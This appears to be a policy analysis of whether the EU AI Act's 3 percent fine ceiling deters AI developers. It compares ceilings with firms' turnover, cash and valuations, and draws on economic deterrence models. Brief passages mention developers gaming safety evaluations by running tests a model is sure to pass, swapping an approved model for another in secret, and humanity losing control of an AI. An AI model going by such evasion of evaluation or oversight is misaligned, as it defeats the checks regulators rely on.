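Google's 2026 fine under the DMA is too recent to show much about its effect, but the Commission had already fined Google €2.4 billion under competition law in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The CJEU upheld that fine in 2024. In 2026 the Commission again found Google favouring its own services, this time under the DMA. Google did change how it displayed rival shopping services after 2017, and the DMA covers more services under a stricter rule. Even so, the 2017 fine, almost three times as large as the 2026 one, did not lead Google to stop favouring its own services in general.

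The Commission's cases are slow too. *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, an Italian legal review, notes in its second issue of 2026 that the CJEU upheld a €4.1 billion competition fine on Google on 2 July. The Commission had adopted its decision against Google in 2018. Unlike the companies fined in Ireland, Google had to pay or provide a guarantee during those eight years.

### Studies of what GDPR fines do

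Case histories cannot show what a company would have done without a fine. Statistical studies can give a better estimate, but few isolate the effect of GDPR fines.

Adrian Ford and colleagues examined share prices after about two dozen GDPR fines on listed companies (*The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, 2023). In an event study, they predicted each share's return from the movement of the market and attributed the difference between the predicted and actual returns to news of the fine. The companies lost about 1 percent of their market value on average in the three days after the announcement. In almost all cases, that loss was much larger than the fine.

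If this result holds generally, the damage to a company's reputation matters more than the amount of the fine. A company worth €50 billion loses €500 million in market value when its share price falls 1 percent, even if the fine is only €5 million. But the study covers so few cases that a handful of companies with other bad news on the same days could account for much of the average fall. It also covers the GDPR's early years, when a fine was more surprising than it is now. A fall in the share price may give managers a reason to comply, but it does not show that they complied.

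*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, with which each site shared visitor data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the drop had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising firms, the group that regulators examined most closely.

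This pattern fits the idea that websites feared enforcement at first and relaxed when little followed, except where regulators seemed to be watching. The evidence is indirect because the authorities had imposed hardly any large fines by then, so the study measures the effect of a new law with a high ceiling, not of any particular fine. Websites may also have removed partners hastily in May 2018 and restored them once they had the right consent forms.

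Neither study tests whether a fine on one company makes its competitors comply. Such a test would compare similar companies before and after one of them was fined, ideally with a group in another country that the news did not affect. It would also need a way to measure compliance from outside. Researchers can count trackers on a website, but they have no comparable way to observe how carefully a company handles data internally.

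### How far this record applies to AI developers

The effect of fines will also be hard to measure under the AI Act. Developers and journalists could read Apple's new terms on the day it published them, and any Facebook user could see the new choice Meta offered. Outsiders can see much less of how an AI developer tests its models, so the Commission would have to request documents or evaluate the models to find out whether a fine had worked.

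The cost of compliance also differs. Meta resisted for years because the authorities were challenging the way it earns money. Many of the AI Act's duties for model providers, such as publishing a summary of training data, cost little compared with the revenue from a successful model, so a modest fine could be enough to enforce them. In a similar case, France fined Google €150 million at the end of 2021 under its cookie rules, because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, and threatened €100,000 for each day of delay beyond three months. Google began adding a "reject all" button in April 2022. But a demand to delay or withdraw a leading model would threaten a developer's position in a fast-moving market, and the company might fight it as hard as Meta did.

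Many of the GDPR's principles date from a 1995 EU directive, and the DMA lists fairly specific practices that gatekeepers must adopt or avoid. Companies still spent years in court over what both laws required. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks is newer and vaguer, so the first fines under the Act may mostly establish what that duty requires.

A fine affects only a company that the authorities can force to pay. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from internet photographs, received GDPR fines of €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022 and €30.5 million from the Netherlands in 2024. France added €5.2 million in overdue periodic penalty payments. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, and there is no public sign that it has paid. The Commission could have the same difficulty with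 a foreign developer that releases a model for free download and has no staff, customers or bank accounts in the EU. The largest American developers have EU offices and paying customers, so they have much more to lose by ignoring a fine.

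## The ceilings against developers' revenues, losses and valuations

For a fine decided in December 2026, the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling is about €347 million for OpenAI and €122 million for Anthropic. It is about €10.7 billion for Alphabet if the whole group's turnover counts. The first two sums are low because they are based on 2025 turnover. Both companies have grown a great deal since then, and Anthropic now takes in €122 million in less than a day.

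### Six developers compared

The ceilings below use an exchange rate of $1.13 to the euro, roughly the average for 2025. The percentages in brackets give each ceiling as a share of the company's value.

| Developer | Turnover in 2025 | Latest annualised revenue | Net profit or loss in 2025 | Value of the company | 3% ceiling | 6% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $50 billion (end of November 2026) | –$38.5 billion | $852 billion (early 2026) | €347 million (0.05%) | €694 million (0.09%) |
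| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | –$42 billion | $2.2 trillion (4 December 2026) | €122 million (0.006%) | €244 million (0.013%) |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | Not used | $132 billion | $3.8 trillion (end of 2025) | €10.7 billion (0.3%) | €21.4 billion (0.6%) |
| Meta | $201 billion | Not used | $60 billion | $1.7 trillion (end of 2025) | €5.3 billion (0.4%) | €10.7 billion (0.7%) |
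| SpaceX, including xAI | About $19 billion | Not used | About –$5 billion | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | €0.5 billion (0.03%) | €1 billion (0.06%) |
| Mistral | Under €350 million | Just over $400 million (early 2026) | Not public | €11.7 billion (September 2025) | €15 million (0.13%) | Under €21 million (under 0.18%) |

The last column is hypothetical for Anthropic and Mistral, which do not run a very large platform.

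OpenAI is private, but its turnover and loss figures come from audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Its valuation dates from a $122 billion funding round (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*) and may have fallen since. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

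Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). By 4 December the shares were trading 45 percent higher (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026), so the company was worth about $2.2 trillion. The figure for SpaceX is its valuation when it went public in June (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

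The net losses of OpenAI and Anthropic overstate how much money they lost, because they include large non-cash charges. About $34 billion of Anthropic's loss was a charge for the rise in value of financing that could later convert into shares. OpenAI had a similar charge of $41.6 billion. Operating losses, which exclude these charges, were $20.9 billion at OpenAI and $8.1 billion at Anthropic.

### Why annualised revenue overstates the ceiling

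Developers and the press usually quote annualised revenue, which scales the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products.

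The legal base, turnover in the preceding financial year, is much lower for a company that is growing fast. Three percent of OpenAI's annualised $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, but the ceiling on a decision in 2026 is about a quarter of that:

3% × $13.07 billion ≈ $392 million ≈ €347 million

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That was about twice its 2025 turnover.

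Annualised revenue can also give a misleading picture of a year's revenue. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, but its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI expected further growth, but at the end of November its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20 percent below its target.

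The quarterly figures are a better guide to the ceilings for 2027, which will depend on turnover in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, 18 percent more than in the first, and $10 billion in the third. If it takes in $12.5 billion in the fourth, its turnover for the year will be about $35 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its turnover for the year will be about $50 billion.

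The estimates for 2027 use an exchange rate of $1.12 to the euro, which The Irish Times used in October in *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

| Developer | 3% ceiling, decision in 2026 | 3% ceiling, decision in 2027 | 6% of turnover, decision in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €347 million | About €0.9 billion | About €1.9 billion |
| Anthropic | €122 million | About €1.3 billion | About €2.7 billion |

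Anthropic's ceiling will rise about elevenfold at the new year. In December it is about a third of OpenAI's, but from January it will probably be higher than OpenAI's. In practice, the Commission may have to wait some months for audited accounts before it can use the new figures.

Because OpenAI's special duties under the DSA start only in January 2027, the €694 million in the first table will never apply to them.

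### How to count sales through partners

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense, Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, here $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

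The two companies would make the same profit on this sale, but it would raise the 3 percent ceiling by $3 for Anthropic and $2.40 for OpenAI.

Different ways of counting partner sales have caused confusion about OpenAI's size. In September 2026, many news outlets reported its annualised revenue as $70 billion, which included partner sales in full so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's usual method, the figure was $50 billion. If these were its turnover figures for a full year, the 3 percent ceiling would be $2.1 billion under the first method and $1.5 billion under the second.

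Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to Nolan. If the cloud providers kept a fifth of those sales, counting only the part Anthropic receives would lower its turnover, and so the ceiling on its fines, by about a tenth.

The AI Act does not specify a method for calculating turnover. The Commission will most likely accept the figure in the company's audited accounts, since a different calculation would give the company another point to contest in court. Two developers with identical sales could then have different ceilings because their contracts with cloud providers differ.

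### What the sums are worth to the companies

For any company above the €15 million floor, 3 percent of turnover is about 11 days of revenue and 6 percent is about 22 days:

3% × 365 ≈ 11 days

6% × 365 ≈ 22 days

The 3 percent ceiling is based on a company's revenue in the preceding financial year. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $109 million a day and Anthropic about $184 million. At that pace, OpenAI would take in the amount of its present ceiling in less than four days, and Anthropic in about 18 hours.

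| The 3% ceiling for a decision in 2026 | OpenAI ($392 million) | Anthropic ($138 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of revenue in 2025 | 11 | 11 |
| Days of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Share of computing costs in 2025 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the money raised in the last completed round | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A 6 percent ceiling would double every figure in the table. The table's computing costs are the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and the $17.2 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft in expenses for that year. Zitron thinks most of OpenAI's sum was for training models, but some of it may have been for other services, and OpenAI also has other suppliers. The last row is based on OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq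 trading debut after record IPO*.

Computing costs are rising along with revenue. Anthropic has to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the 12 months from November 2026, according to AP. Its present ceiling equals about 17 hours of that spending, and the higher ceiling for 2027, about $1.5 billion, would equal eight days.

An ordinary business setback could cost a developer more than the present ceiling. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion. If both had left, the lost revenue would have been about eight times the largest fine the AI Act now allows, although Anthropic would also have saved the cost of serving them.

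The ceilings are large for Alphabet and Meta, even compared with their spending on computing. In 2025, Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital investments, mostly in servers and data centres, and Meta spent about $72 billion. The 3 percent ceiling equals 13 percent of that spending for Alphabet and 8 percent for Meta. It also equals about a tenth of each company's yearly profit, and a 6 percent fine would equal about a fifth. A company with a high-turnover advertising business can therefore face a much larger AI Act fine than a specialist AI developer, even if their models are equally dangerous.

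### Turnover against valuation

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make in future, whereas the ceilings depend on what it sold in the past. Alphabet's value at the end of 2025 was about nine times its turnover for that year. Anthropic's value in December 2026 was more than 470 times its 2025 turnover. Dividing the ceiling by these multiples gives the percentages in the first table:

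Alphabet: 3% ÷ 9.4 ≈ 0.3%

Anthropic: 3% ÷ 473 ≈ 0.006%

Both companies have the same ceiling as a share of turnover. Relative to company value, the ceiling looks about 50 times smaller for Anthropic only because investors expect Anthropic to grow much more. A fine equal to its entire 2025 turnover would have been only 0.2 percent of its value.

The comparison shows how much money can depend on a decision about a model. If Anthropic's managers thought that postponing a release for extra safety tests would lower the company's value by 0.01 percent, they would expect shareholders to lose about $220 million, more than the 3 percent ceiling of $138 million. Investors would hardly notice a change that small, since the shares gained 45 percent in just over two weeks.

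Valuation would still be a poor legal base for a fine. A company cannot spend its market value, which is calculated by applying the price of the few shares that investors trade to all the others. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares equal to about 5 percent of its value at the offer price. OpenAI has no daily share price, and Forlini reports that it has lowered its target valuation for a new funding round. If the ceiling followed valuation, the Commission and the company would first have to agree on a figure that could change during the dispute, whereas audited turnover leaves much less to dispute.

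The gap between turnover and valuation should also narrow if the companies grow as investors hope. If Anthropic's turnover were $50 billion, its ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would equal 0.07 percent of its present valuation instead of 0.006 percent. If growth disappointed investors, the valuation would probably fall, which would also make the ceiling a larger share of it.

### Paying a fine out of cash

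Comparing a fine with a company's revenue or valuation can make it look easier to pay than it is. Alphabet can pay a fine from its profits, but a company that spends more than it earns has to use money it raised for other purposes. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Landymore gives the loss as $13.5 billion, probably because the adjusted figure leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares.

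Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. A fine at the 6 percent level in 2027, about $2.1 billion, would shorten that by 17 days, and one at 3 percent would shorten it by eight to nine days. OpenAI could pay either sum, or provide a financial guarantee while it challenged the fine in court.

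The larger danger for OpenAI is that a fine might frighten investors. It has already cut the target for its funding round to $20 billion and is still struggling to complete it. A $2.1 billion fine would be more than a tenth of that sum. OpenAI also plans to go public in 2027. If the Commission fined it shortly before then, investors might pay less for the shares or wait to see whether more fines or EU restrictions on its models would follow.

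Adrian Ford and colleagues found that companies lost an average of 1 percent of their value after GDPR fines. For OpenAI, a 1 percent fall would be $8.5 billion, more than 20 times its current 3 percent ceiling. But a private AI developer's valuation depends more on its latest model and sales, so a fine could have a much smaller effect, particularly if investors had expected it.

Anthropic's finances are stronger than its net loss suggests. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts its available money at $131 billion shortly before it raised another $81.3 billion.

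However, Anthropic has promised much of its money to suppliers. AP reports that it has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion, and Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of that or had to pay it regardless of how much capacity it used. Anthropic therefore cannot easily cut its computing costs to pay an unexpected bill. That would matter if revenue fell sharply and lenders became nervous, but at present even the 2027 ceiling of about $1.5 billion is around 1 percent of the money Anthropic held before its share sale.

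### Where the €15 million applies

Among the six developers, only Mistral clearly has a turnover below €500 million, the level under which the AI Act's fixed sum sets the ceiling. It does not appear to have published its turnover for 2025, but press reports put its annualised revenue at just over $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year before. Because revenue rose so steeply, the total for 2025 must have been well under $400 million (about €350 million).

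At a turnover of €350 million, 3 percent would be €10.5 million, so the fixed sum of €15 million applies instead. It would be about 4.3 percent of turnover, or 16 days of revenue. If turnover was really €200 million, the same sum would be 7.5 percent of it, or 27 days:

€15 million ÷ €200 million × 365 ≈ 27 days

The maximum fine could therefore take more days of revenue from Mistral than from OpenAI or Google. Mistral's ceiling is also larger as a share of the company's value, at 0.13 percent compared with 0.05 percent for OpenAI. Still, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and the maximum fine of €15 million is less than 1 percent of that, so it would be unpleasant but would not threaten the company's survival.

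The fixed sum may not apply to Mistral for much longer. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said he expects revenue of more than €1 billion in 2026, which would put the ceiling for a decision in 2027 above €30 million.

The fixed sum could apply to xAI if the Commission had to ignore its parent companies. Press reports put xAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at about $107 million, apparently excluding the social network X. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about €380 million.

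| Turnover counted for xAI | Approximate turnover in 2025 | AI Act ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| xAI alone | Under €400 million | €15 million |
| xAI and X | Over €3 billion | About €100 million |
| SpaceX, including both | About €17 billion | About €500 million |

The ceiling for SpaceX as a whole is more than 30 times the ceiling for xAI alone. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News. The SpaceX ceiling equals about 0.8 percent of that amount, and the xAI ceiling about 0.02 percent.

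## What a 3 percent ceiling can and cannot deter

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling is €1.2 billion. That is far more than it costs to meet most of the Act's duties, so a realistic prospect of a fine near the ceiling should be enough to make the developer comply with them. But such a fine may be less than the developer could gain by skipping six weeks of safety tests before a major release, and it is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would do.

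### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they could from using their time and money in another way. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, a fine deters if:

probability of the fine × amount of the fine > gain from the breach

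Suppose a breach would bring in €100 million and the fine would be €300 million. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the expected fine is €75 million and the breach is profitable on average. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected fine is €150 million, which is more than the breach would bring in.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, while one who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment.

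Catching offenders costs money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk is to punish rarely but very heavily. Under the AI Act, the ceiling and the duty of proportionality limit each fine, so the Commission has to catch a larger share of breaches instead. To deter a breach worth €600 million to a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, it needs at least a 50 percent chance of imposing the maximum fine if the ceiling is 3 percent of turnover, and at least a 25 percent chance if the ceiling is 6 percent.

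### Removing the gain or matching the harm

Suppose a company saves €10 million by leaving out a safeguard, and this does €50 million of harm to other people. If one such breach in four leads to a fine, any fine above €40 million makes the breach unprofitable on average. The fine has to be €200 million for the company to pay, on average, for the harm it causes.

A fine equal to the harm works like a price for causing it. If leaving out a safeguard would save a company €60 million and cause less harm than that, the company would leave it out and pay the fine. Many economists would accept that result because the saving exceeds the harm. A fine that removes the company's gain is meant to stop the conduct, however profitable it is.

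The AI Act does not let a provider pay to be excused from testing its model, so the first question is whether a fine at the ceiling can remove the gain from a breach. Becker thought removing the gain was not enough by itself, because that aim ignores what society spends on enforcement.

### A six-week delay

Imagine that a developer with a turnover of €40 billion has a new model ready, but proper safety tests would take another six weeks. If it skips them, it has a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine. The expected cost is:

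25% × 3% × €40 billion = €300 million

25% × 6% × €40 billion = €600 million

The developer takes in about €4.6 billion in six weeks:

€40 billion × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ €4.6 billion

The provider would not lose all of that by waiting, because most customers would keep using the existing model. The profit at risk depends on how many customers would switch to a rival, and for how long.

| Profit at risk, as a share of six weeks' revenue | Gain from skipping the tests | 3% ceiling (expected cost €300 million) | 6% ceiling (expected cost €600 million) |
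|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €230 million | Deters | Deters |
| 10% | €460 million | Does not deter | Deters |
| 20% | €921 million | Does not deter | Does not deter |

Doubling the ceiling changes the developer's choice only if the profit at risk is between 6.5 and 13 percent of six weeks' revenue. The next table shows how that range depends on the probability of a maximum fine.

| Probability of a maximum fine | A 3% ceiling deters if the profit at risk is below | A 6% ceiling deters if it is below |
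|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 13% | 26% |
| 100% | 26% | 52% |

These figures assume the maximum fine, which the Commission has not come close to imposing on a large group. If the developer expected a fine of 0.4 percent of turnover, like those imposed on Temu and AliExpress under the DSA, the fine would be €160 million and its expected cost €40 million. Skipping the tests would then be profitable if the delay put more than 0.9 percent of six weeks' revenue at risk. A higher ceiling would change that calculation only if the developer also expected higher fines.

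A fine paid years later also costs less in today's money. If the developer could earn 10 percent a year on its capital, a three-year wait would cut the expected cost from €300 million to €225 million under the 3 percent ceiling, and from €600 million to €451 million under the 6 percent ceiling. But the maximum fine rises with the developer's turnover. If turnover grew by 10 percent a year, the two effects would cancel out. If turnover doubled over the three years, the expected cost of a maximum 3 percent fine would rise to €451 million.

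The example also assumes that a developer that runs the tests is safe from a fine. If the Commission's standard for adequate tests were so unclear that careful testing only lowered the chance of a fine from 25 to 10 percent, testing properly would reduce the developer's expected fine by 15 percent of €1.2 billion, or €180 million. Clearer guidance on what counts as adequate could restore some of the lost deterrence without changing the ceiling.

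### Is the ceiling too low?

The case for a higher ceiling depends on fines being rare, breaches earning more than the expected fine, and companies responding to expected cost.

The Commission's record partly supports the idea that fines will be rare. It has imposed three known fines under the DSA in more than three years and none yet on a model provider. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in Lawfare in May 2026 that the Office had too few people for its task. He cited the policy group Pour Demain, which wants at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

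Fines also have to withstand court challenges. In March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled Amazon's €746 million GDPR fine, which had been upheld the year before. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not assessed whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101, the Commission also has to establish intent or negligence.

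Political pressure may make fines even rarer. Stan reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026. If larger fines bring larger threats, the Commission could be more reluctant to use a higher ceiling.

The AI Office supervises few companies. It sent its first formal requests to about 30, and it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic within about ten weeks of gaining its powers. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. The chance of a fine is probably much higher for a public incident at a leading developer than for a careless test that nobody outside the company knows about. A low chance of a fine therefore weakens deterrence most for hidden breaches like the careless test.

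Whether a breach earns more than the expected fine depends on the duty. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that making an AI system or model comply with the Act can cost as much as €400,000. For the developer in the example, even a 1 percent chance of a maximum fine means an expected cost of €12 million, 30 times as much. The ceiling is clearly high enough for duties such as publishing a training summary. It could be too low for a duty that delays a release, and it would almost certainly be too low if the first company to release would lead the market for years.

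The same study warns that heavy penalties and high compliance costs together encourage "avoision", or obeying the letter of a law while avoiding its purpose. For example, a developer might run a test it knows its model will pass, and a higher ceiling would not prevent that.

Companies do not always respond to the expected cost of a fine. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfident founders and managers' focus on short-term profit among the things that can distort decisions about safety. A founder who is certain that the Commission will find nothing expects no fine, however high the ceiling is.

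Other motives can make companies more careful than the fine alone would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. The paper models two companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When their models are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, both may pause without any fine, partly because each expects that if it races, the other will too. Beyond a certain level of danger, both race. Statements of support are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do with a finished model and a rival close behind.

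Christoph calls the AI Act's fines substantial "by any measure", and the arithmetic supports this for routine duties. The claim that 3 percent is too low is most convincing for a breach that is hard to detect and saves a large developer weeks in a close race with competitors. Such a breach could easily be worth more than the expected fine even under a 6 percent ceiling.

### What else a company can lose

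A company risks more than a fine. On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and he said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

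If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €8 billion a year, it would lose as much revenue from 55 days off the EU market as from a maximum 3 percent fine:

€1.2 billion ÷ €8 billion × 365 ≈ 55 days

A withdrawal needs no long fining procedure, but it affects only EU sales. A developer might still take the risk if it expected to win customers worldwide from a six-week lead.

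Customers can impose their own penalty by leaving. Companies that build products on a model need its documentation to meet their own duties, so they have a legal reason to avoid a provider that breaks the rules. But Trout finds that market pressure is weakest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders rather than a product's own users. A law firm can switch providers if a chatbot gives it invented court cases, but the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot were probably never its customers. The systemic-risk duties are meant to prevent catastrophes of this kind.

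Victims may be able to sue under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Damages, like fines, help to deter a company only up to the amount it can pay.

A finding of a breach could also alarm investors, as share prices after early GDPR fines suggest. Suppose that lost customers and more expensive financing would cost the developer another €1 billion whenever the Commission fined it. The expected cost of skipping the tests would then be:

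25% × (€1.2 billion + €1 billion) = €550 million with a 3 percent ceiling

25% × (€2.4 billion + €1 billion) = €850 million with a 6 percent ceiling

Doubling the ceiling now raises the expected cost by 55 percent instead of 100 percent, because the company also loses from the finding itself. The ceiling matters less as that loss grows.

### Could the fines keep models out of Europe?

The opposite complaint is that fines of this size discourage companies from offering their models in the EU. A company has a financial reason to leave if its expected fines exceed its EU profits. Suppose a developer tries to comply but still sees a 5 percent chance each year of a maximum fine, and keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit. With a 3 percent ceiling, leaving pays only if the EU provides less than this share of its turnover:

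5% × 3% ÷ 20% = 0.75%

With a 6 percent ceiling, the figure is 1.5 percent. Few large developers are likely to earn so little in the EU, so neither ceiling should drive them out. Their public statements are consistent with this. Stan quotes OpenAI's Tom Gordon as saying that the company has "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the Act, and Google as saying that it is "dedicated to meeting all applicable rules". Companies usually say such things about regulators. Stronger evidence is that both already do business in the EU under the GDPR's higher ceiling, and Google also does so under those of the DSA and the DMA.

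The complaint is stronger for a company with large sales elsewhere and few in the EU, because the ceiling depends on worldwide turnover. It is also stronger for a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing from EU users, and for a start-up that faces the fixed €15 million ceiling. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an estimate that the Act could add up to 17 percent to the development costs of the projects it affects. That expense may discourage a small company from launching more than the fine does, because the company is sure to incur the expense and unlikely to be fined.

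Providers are more likely to delay EU releases than to leave the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about using Europeans' data for training under the GDPR, not about the AI Act's fines. Unclear rules can delay a launch whether the ceiling is 3 or 6 percent, although a higher ceiling increases the possible fine for misreading them.

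### Harm beyond any fine

Fines cannot match the harm from the worst outcomes because no company could pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains this with a person who has $30,000 and could cause a $100,000 accident. That person treats the accident as if it cost $30,000, since nobody can collect more. The paper's other example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. The company may take too little care, and it may build a plant it would not have built if it had to pay for the full risk.

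In the magazine Noema, the American law professor Gabriel Weil applies the argument to an AI system that kills one million people. If the authorities valued each life at €3 million, the harm would be €3 trillion, or 75 times the annual turnover of the developer in the example. The maximum fine would cover 0.04 percent of the harm under the 3 percent ceiling and 0.08 percent under the 6 percent ceiling. A fine of 100 percent of turnover would cover 1.3 percent. Weil argues that once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the damage gets worse.

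If humanity lost control of an AI system altogether, there might be no court or regulator left to collect a fine. The developer would lose its business anyway, so the threat of a fine would add no deterrence.

A fine can still prevent a catastrophe if the Commission imposes it for poor precautions before anything goes wrong. Such a fine need not match the possible harm. In Shavell's model, companies that are liable only when negligent can avoid all liability by taking proper care, so they may take it even when their assets are smaller than the damage they could cause. Article 101 of the AI Act likewise requires intent or negligence. If proper tests cost €50 million and a careless developer has a one-in-four chance of a fine, any fine above €200 million gives it a financial reason to run them, even if the possible harm is in the trillions. The Act's ceiling is high enough to deter that developer,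 provided the Commission can recognise careless testing.

### Duties that apply before release

Because the fine does not reflect the possible harm, a developer cannot use it to judge how much care to take. The law and the AI Office have to specify that. One remedy Shavell lists for the problem he describes is safety rules that a company must satisfy before it begins a risky activity, but he adds that their quality is limited by the regulator's ability to design them. They also leave companies with too strong an incentive to engage in the activity, because a company that follows the rules does not pay for the remaining risk.

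American nuclear law combines both approaches. Operators need a licence to run a reactor, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability for radiation damage at the insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the cap limits what victims can claim but not how much harm an accident can do. Prevention therefore depends heavily on the licence and the inspections that go with it.

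Under the AI Act, developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. If they did, a developer that had not finished its tests would lose revenue from every week of delay, and the Commission would not have to detect a breach and win a court case before that loss began. *Certified Safe* (2024) points to a further advantage of requiring approval, known from the regulation of medicines. A company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to be honest with the regulator now, and AI companies would soon need approval again because newer models overtake the best ones every year.

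Requiring approval would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and the AI Office would need many more experts to decide quickly. A developer could also get one model approved and secretly use another. *Certified Safe* describes detecting such tricks as a deep challenge, although regulators can detect the large-scale training that a powerful model requires.

Neither fines nor safety tests necessarily slow a race between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each gains from its own speed but bears only part of the danger this adds. In the model, they complete the last and most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, the risk would fall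 to about 54 percent. A common limit on the pace of research would lengthen the same stretch to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent.

The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a published scenario, so the results are not a forecast. But they do illustrate a limit of Article 101. The Commission can fine a provider for handling risks badly, but the Act sets no maximum speed.

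### Proposals for change

Some who want stronger deterrence are asking for more enforcement within the present ceiling. Pour Demain has called for more staff, and civil society groups and members of the European Parliament demanded in the autumn's open letter that the Commission use all its powers. Either change would raise the probability of a fine. In 2023 Parliament proposed a lower ceiling of 2 percent for model providers, which would have cut the expected cost in the six-week example to €200 million.

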